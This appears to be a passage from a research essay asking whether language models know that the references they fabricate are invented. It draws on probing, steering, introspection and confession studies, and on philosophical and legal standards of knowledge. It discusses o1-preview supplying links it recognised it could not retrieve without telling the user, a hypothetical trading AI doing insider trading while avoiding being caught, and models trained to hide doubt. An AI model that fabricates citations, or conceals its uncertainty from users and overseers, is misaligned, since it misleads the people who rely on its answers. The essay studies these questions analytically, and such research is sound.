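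This fits the steering experiments on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, in which a feature for unfamiliar names increased abstention. It also counts against the simplest version of the unknowing-error view. However, these averages include base models, which cite very little, and questions about nonexistent works might be recognisable from their wording. The instruction also helped some checkpoints far more than others.

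A drop in fabrication doesn't necessarily mean that models honestly abstain more often. Naboulsi counted a response with no citations as free of fabrication, whether or not it admitted uncertainty. Citing fell sharply, but the paper describes abstention in these models as close to zero, so many responses probably just left out the references.

The instruction may also have created some of the doubt. Being told that a source might not exist could prompt the model to use information it would otherwise have ignored. The experiment therefore shows that the models could distinguish many of these questions when the prompt gave them a reason to, but not that they had registered the same doubt when they answered without the instruction.

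### Can a model report its own doubt?

A user can ask a model whether it doubted a reference, but an accurate reply would have to depend on the doubt itself. The evidence so far is mixed. The models that Kadavath and colleagues trained predicted fairly well which trivia questions they could answer, but Gemma 2 2B was overconfident about unfamiliar names.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to report its own failures. After GPT-5 Thinking answered, they asked it to describe any way it had failed to follow its instructions. They rewarded this confession only for honesty, and that reward did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model had nothing to gain by hiding a failure. In tests that included hallucination, the model often admitted its failures, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

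Having a model confess after it answers could help users a great deal, but the confession is weaker evidence of what the model registered while answering, because the model can read an invented reference and judge it afresh. GPT-4 did this when Agrawal and colleagues asked whether the titles it had generated existed.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model's later reports can draw on its earlier hidden states. He added the hidden-state pattern for a concept while a model was running and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, identified the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

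In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was not. When he also added the matching concept to the model's hidden states before the word, the model more often answered that it was. The visible text was the same either way, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier hidden states.

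This makes it possible in principle for a model to report doubt that it had while writing a reference, instead of judging the finished reference anew. But Lindsey's experiments tested whether models notice added concepts, not natural uncertainty, and even the best models usually failed. To test doubt about references, researchers could strengthen an unknown-entity feature while a model writes a citation, then stop strengthening it and ask how sure the model had been. If the model reported lower confidence while the citation stayed the same, its report would reflect the earlier signal.

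### Awareness while writing the reference

The brownie trace is still the best published candidate for awareness as the model wrote, because the reminder came before the links and the model acted on it. It is reasonable to conclude that o1-preview registered that it could not look up the links, and sometimes did so without telling the user. The stronger conclusion, that it believed those particular links were false, depends on whether such reminders are rarer when the links are real.

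Naboulsi's results don't extend that conclusion to other models. Changing the request can make a model supply a doubtful citation it would otherwise withhold, but this would also happen in a model that doesn't check what it can recall unless instructed to. Naboulsi doesn't claim that the models are deceptive, and notes that a model could fabricate a citation without representing the difference between real and invented references at all.

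## What would count as knowing

Whether o1-preview knew that its brownie links were invented depends partly on what counts as knowing. Philosophers' standards range from carrying information to believing that a particular statement is false. Criminal law has its own standard for people who suspect a fact but never confirm it.

### Information that a probe can decode

By the least demanding standard, a system knows a fact if its internal states carry information about it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the philosophical tradition behind this idea, in which smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer carries information about temperature. If carrying information is enough to represent the world, nothing in particular prevents a language model from doing so, and a probe is a natural way to check whether it does.

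The best argument for this standard is that information can shape what a system does even when the system cannot express it. Shah and colleagues want overseers to learn everything an AI system "knew" when it produced an output. That includes rules of thumb the system picked up in training, which they compare to a person's unconscious biases. A manager who rejects applicants because of such a bias can't give the real reason, but an investigator would still want to find it.

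The trouble is that carrying information is very easy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property of a sentence as the sentence itself does. Processing a sentence cannot add any:

I(Z; h(s)) ≤ I(Z; s)

Here *s* is the sentence, *h(s)* is its hidden states, *Z* is the property, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If someone can recover the sentence from the hidden states, the two sides are equal.

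The same reasoning applies to references. Suppose a model's hidden states preserve the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". A decoder with a complete library catalogue built in could recover the title, look it up and classify the book as nonexistent, but all the knowledge of which books exist would be in the decoder.

Researchers can avoid this by limiting the probe and comparing it with a baseline. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measure how much a probe gains from hidden states when it already has the baseline's information. Their baseline was the identity of each word. For citations, it could be the text of the reference, so that a probe would get no credit for detecting a recent date. This makes decodability a stricter standard, but a model could meet it without using the information.

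### Information that the model uses

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that part of a model represents a property:

1. its activations carry information about the property;
2. the model uses that information to perform its task;
3. the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test for use, she proposes removing only that information from the activations and observing how the rest of the model behaves. The best argument for requiring use is that a representation the model uses helps explain its behavior. If Gemma 2 2B uses an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar, we can say that it would have answered differently without that signal.

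Ferrando and colleagues came closest to this test when they stopped Gemma's layers from writing in the direction of the unknown-entity feature, which made the model abstain much less.

Under Harding's third condition, a representation can explain failures as well as successes. She imagines a model that wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Karpathy seems similar, since features that usually accompany a known answer were active when the model named the wrong paper.

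*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out this condition and objects to defining representation relative to a task. But a task-relative definition is useful for citations, because a feature might control whether a model declines to answer questions about athletes and have no effect when it writes a bibliography. It would then be misleading to say without qualification that the model uses the feature.

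The two philosophers who criticised lie detectors require more before they call a representation belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

1. Accuracy: it should be right about things the model can be expected to have right. Someone interpreting an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. For references, the equivalent would be very famous works.
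2. Coherence: it should respect logic and probability, and rewording a sentence should not change it. Researchers can test this without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd.
3. Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work across subjects.
4. Use: the model should use it as one would use a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence of use.

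No single criterion is enough, because other properties can coincide with truth. In many sets of test statements, for example, the true ones are also the ones that are easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes for accuracy alone. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

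The known signals of citation errors do poorly on uniformity. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a probe trained to detect errors in one part of a reference performed close to chance on the other parts. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model with piecemeal signals would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation. They also expect better methods to reveal kinds of uniformity that simple probes miss, so this conclusion could change.

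### Information available for reasoning and report

Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, distinguishes experience from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is poised for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. This definition concerns what a content does in a system, so a model could in principle meet it without having experiences. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to include animals that have no language.

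The best argument for this standard comes from blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can reliably guess whether an X or an O is there. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it, and a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. It would be odd to say the patient knows the glass is there.

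Block describes a similar condition in people who cannot recognise faces. Some say a face is unfamiliar but are very good at choosing which of two names, such as Reagan or Bush, belongs to it. GPT-4o likewise often picked the right author list out of four when it could not name the authors itself. A forced choice can reveal information that the person or model can use for little else.

Blindsight also helps explain why a model's later judgement of its own reference is weak evidence about what it knew earlier. A blindsight patient can reason about the X after hearing and believing his own guess, but Block treats that as a different state from the one that produced the guess. GPT-4's later doubts about titles it generated may likewise be new states.

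However, a model can meet the standard without expressing a doubt. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* explains that "poised" means being disposed to do something in a certain way. A model could therefore write an invented reference without comment and still have access to its doubt, if the doubt would have guided its reasoning had the occasion arisen.

A report also has to describe the doubt correctly. Haiku's steered reply about Karpathy wrongly attributed the doubt to an unclear question instead of missing knowledge. Newer models also confuse these two problems. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 leading models on more than 3,500 questions and found that even the best struggled to tell an ambiguous question from one beyond their ability.

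### A belief that the statement is false

The strictest standard requires the model to believe that the particular statement is false. The best argument for this standard is that lying ordinarily requires such a belief. A quiz contestant who doesn't know the answer can guess without lying, even though everyone, including the contestant, knows it is a guess. Indifference to whether an answer is true would be a separate case.

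This standard differs from the others mainly in what the model has to know. A model could reason about its own ignorance, report it accurately and still have no belief about whether "Kevin Meng" is the wrong author. The four standards also don't form a strict hierarchy, since people sometimes believe things they cannot put into words.

### Awareness of a high probability

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal law in US states, sets the standard for knowledge between suspicion and certainty. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability" that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The Ninth Circuit supported this approach in *United States v. Jewell* (1976) by arguing that people ordinarily say they know things they are not absolutely certain of.

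Marcus writes in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness* that the drafters had in mind someone who is aware that a fact probably exists but does not find out whether it does. The rule covers existing facts, such as whether a case is real. If an offence depends on the result of someone's conduct, the person must be aware that the result is "practically certain".

States differ on how much of the rule they accept. The Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) has it almost word for word. Montana's version, as quoted by the North Dakota Legislative Assembly, leaves out the exception for people who believe otherwise. Missouri's legislature did not adopt the rule, so the court in *State v. Nations* (reproduced by Open Casebook) required the prosecution to prove that the defendant was actually aware of the fact.

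Suppose a model's internal estimate gives a 90% chance that a reference is invented. Most people would call that high, although the Code gives no figure. If the model is aware of that estimate and does not actually believe the work exists, it counts as knowing under the Delaware rule that the reference is invented. Missouri's rule would require more than the estimate.

Suppose each of ten references in a bibliography has a 70% chance of being real, independently of the others. Each one is probably real, but the chance that at least one is invented is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A model aware of this would know that its list contains an invented reference without knowing which one it is.

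It is harder to say when a probability amounts to a belief. Suppose that a 90% probability is enough, and that each of ten references independently has a 90% chance of being invented. The model would then believe that each reference is invented, but the chance that all ten are invented is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The legal rule avoids this puzzle because it requires only awareness of the probability.

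### From an estimate to awareness

A probe's output of 10% does not show that the model is aware of anything. The number may reflect the mix of references used to train the probe, as well as the model's hidden state. Suppose researchers train a probe on equal numbers of real and invented references, and it gives one reference a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. If they had used nine real references for every invented one, and nothing else had changed, the odds would be nine times as high, and the same hidden state would give an estimate of 50%.

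Offering a person payment could reveal how likely they think it is that a cited work exists. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a rule that pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false, where *x* is the probability the person announces. Someone who thinks a work has a 10% chance of existing expects 91 cents from announcing 10%, 75 cents from announcing 50% and 27 cents from announcing 90%, so they do best by announcing what they believe. But models cannot receive money, and it is unclear that they would care about it. Using the payments as a training reward might teach a model to make an estimate it had not made before.

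To show awareness, researchers would therefore need other evidence:

1. The estimate is about whether this work exists. Adding a genuine catalogue entry to the prompt should raise it, even if the title remains unfamiliar.
2. It is coherent. A 10% chance that the work exists should go with a 90% chance that it does not, however the question is worded.
3. It is present while the model writes the reference, and does not first arise when the model reads it back.
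4. It guides several kinds of behaviour. Changing it should affect whether the model cites the work, whether it searches for it, how it answers when asked how sure it is, and what it concludes from the work's existence.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Freedman and Toni which suggests that models cannot report how likely they think a claim is in a way that obeys the basic rules of probability. That research concerns stated probabilities, so a model's internal estimates could still be coherent.

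One could test the last condition by changing the stakes. Suppose the model is told that a real reference earns one point, an invented one loses *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. If it estimates a 10% chance that the reference is real, citing is worthwhile only if 0.1 > 0.9*c*, so a model maximising its points should cite when the penalty is 0.05 and abstain when it is 0.2. At an estimate of 50%, it should keep citing until the penalty reaches 1. If steering the estimate changed the penalty at which the model switches to abstaining in this way, that would be good evidence that the model uses the estimate as a probability. A simple reflex that makes abstention more likely would not respond to the penalty like this.

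### The standards applied to five cases

The first three standards in the table below concern a sign that the answer is missing or unsound, while the last two concern whether the particular statement is false.

| Case | Decodable | Used | Available for reasoning and report | Aware of a high probability | Believes it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku credits Karpathy with a paper he did not write | Unclear | No | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
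| A model answers although its unfamiliar-name features are active | Yes | Contested | Contested | Contested | No evidence |
| A model gives wrong authors under a real title | Yes | Contested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| A reasoning trace admits that the model cannot retrieve its links | Yes | Probably | Yes | Contested | Contested |
| A model makes a confident error | Weakly | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

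In the Karpathy case, a probe might have decoded a warning from the "known answer" features, which were much weaker than for Michael Jordan, but nobody trained one to find out. Haiku itself did not use any sign that the answer was missing, because its "can't answer" features were nearly inactive.

No one has documented the unfamiliar-name case for a citation, so its row describes what we could say if it occurred. If removing the features made the model answer more readily, they were in use and something else had outweighed them, though some might deny this because the model answered anyway. Whether the model could report the signal is also open to dispute, since steering only slightly changed what Gemma 2 2B said about its own certainty.

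The legal standard is contested here because unfamiliarity is not itself a probability of error. A guess at a stranger's birthday is almost certainly wrong, but a guess that the stranger is not left-handed is probably right. The features would contribute to awareness only if the model combined them with an estimate of how easy the question is to guess.

Probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct detected wrong authors very well, though nobody tested them separately on references with real titles. Whether the model uses this signal is contested, because the gain from switching off the chosen neurons was small enough to be due to chance. No one has tested whether the model could report the signal or reason with it.

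o1-preview's trace about links meets the reporting standard for one fact, that the model could not retrieve web addresses, and the model probably acted on it. A detailed address that nobody can check is likely to be wrong, but the trace doesn't draw that conclusion. If it had contained the sentence "these addresses are probably wrong", the legal standard would be met, assuming that the sentence reflected the model's actual computation. For the strictest standard, the model would have to treat a particular address as false.

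A model is least likely to count as knowing that a citation is false when the error is a confident one. The probes that Cheang and colleagues tested were weak at detecting errors built on familiar associations, and nobody has shown that the model uses whatever signal they found. If a model gives the same wrong author every time and reasons from that answer, it may qualify for the Code's exception for someone who actually believes otherwise.

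### Knowing what the developer intends

Under Shah and colleagues' short definition, a model is misaligned only if it knows that it is causing harm its developer does not intend, so knowing that a reference is invented is not enough. They developed their categories to address severe harm but write that the categories apply to harms from AI in general, which would include harm from a lawyer's reliance on an invented case.

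General training against fabrication could supply the missing knowledge. A model trained on thousands of conversations in which it declines to invent references could retain what it learned about its developer's wishes, just as an accountant knows the rules on expenses even while thinking about something else. Shah and colleagues count everything that training has built into a system, so on their account this knowledge need not be active when the model fabricates a citation.

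If a model has learned not to invent facts about athletes, but that training has no influence when it writes a bibliography, it has not learned the rule against inventing references. Researchers could first ask the model, in a separate session, whether its developer accepts invented references. They could then look for hidden states that represent the rule and strengthen them while the model writes a reference. If the model then invented fewer references, the rule was able to affect the bibliography but had not been active enough to prevent the error.

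Naboulsi's instruction to admit uncertainty cannot settle this, because it may have either taught the models something new about what was wanted or prompted them to use what they already knew.

A model can also learn the wrong rule in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that trades shares and is rewarded for profits and penalized when caught trading on inside information. It might come to "honestly believe" that its actions are legitimate. They still class this as misalignment, because their fuller definition includes harm caused by the training process, including by a faulty reward.

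Similarly, a model rewarded for references that nobody checked might treat plausible references as what its developer wants. It would then not know that it was acting against its developer's intent, so it would not meet the short definition, read in the ordinary sense. But under the fuller definition, the faulty reward would make its behaviour misaligned, whether or not anything in its hidden states distinguished real references from invented ones. The brownie trace might be such a case, but there is no published evidence of the reward that led to it.

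Taken very literally, the fuller definition would classify almost every error as misalignment. Haiku's recognition of Karpathy's name, for example, is an internal factor that a probe could find. It contributed to a wrong answer, and Haiku's designers would not endorse answering for that reason. But Shah and colleagues also describe mistakes, which they attribute to a lack of capability or information. In their example, an AI system failed to recognise sarcasm and seriously suggested adding glue to pizza. The Karpathy case and most confident errors fit this description better than they fit misalignment.

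Answering while unfamiliar-name features are active would be misalignment only if those features were relevant to whether the answer was false and the model also knew its developer's relevant wishes. Wrong authors under a real title should count as mistakes unless someone shows that the signal affects what the model writes. The trace is the best candidate for misalignment, but it could also be a mistake, since Shah and colleagues' categories can overlap.

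Criminal law does not usually require a person to know that their conduct is an offence in order to be guilty of it (*Model Penal Code*, section 2.02(9)). But there is good reason to consider such knowledge when the aim is to repair a model. A model that thinks its developer wants placeholder references may only need clearer instructions, while one that knows its developer objects and writes them anyway needs a different remedy.

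### Too much knowledge or too little

One objection to the loose standards is that any system that stores information would count as knowing it. A hard drive containing a library catalogue has information about which books exist, but nobody thinks it knows that *Varghese* is invented. Conditional probing does not fully answer this objection, because the drive contains information that the text of a reference does not.

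Requiring that the information be used is a better reply, since the drive does nothing with its catalogue. But a thermostat uses information about temperature, and most people would hesitate to say it knows the room is cold. Herrmann and Levinstein's other criteria exclude the thermostat, because it has one fixed response and nothing that works across subjects or logical combinations of statements. The features in Gemma 2 are somewhere between a thermostat and a belief. They work for players, films, cities and songs, and affect both recall and whether the model declines to answer, but no one has shown the model can reason with them.

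Defenders of the loose standard can also reply that overseers don't need to settle whether the model "knows" a reference is invented. If a probe finds a signal that reliably predicts fabrication, overseers can use it to stop invented references either way. This is a good reason to look for such signals, but it does little to support calling the model dishonest.

The opposite objection is that strict standards would let a system avoid the label because its parts do not communicate. A law firm might have one department that checks whether cases exist and another that writes the briefs, and the two might never speak. The writers could then truthfully deny knowing that a case was invented, but that would hardly excuse the firm. A developer could create the same situation by training a model never to express its uncertainty.

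The legal concept of wilful blindness offers a partial answer. *Willful Blindness* (Childs, 2024) quotes the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Global-Tech* (2011), which applies the term to someone who takes "deliberate actions to avoid confirming a high probability of wrongdoing". That could fit the managers who kept the departments apart, or a developer who trained a model to hide its doubts. It fits the model poorly unless the model took steps to avoid finding out.

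Strict standards for knowledge also don't have to excuse everyone who fails to meet them. Under the Code, a person who is unaware of a risk can still be negligent if he should have been aware of it. Similarly, we can say that a model did not know a reference was invented and still hold its developer responsible for ignoring a warning that a probe could have found. If a model's doubt never affects its answer, the model needs training or engineering that connects the two. A model that reasons from its doubt and cites the work anyway already has that connection.
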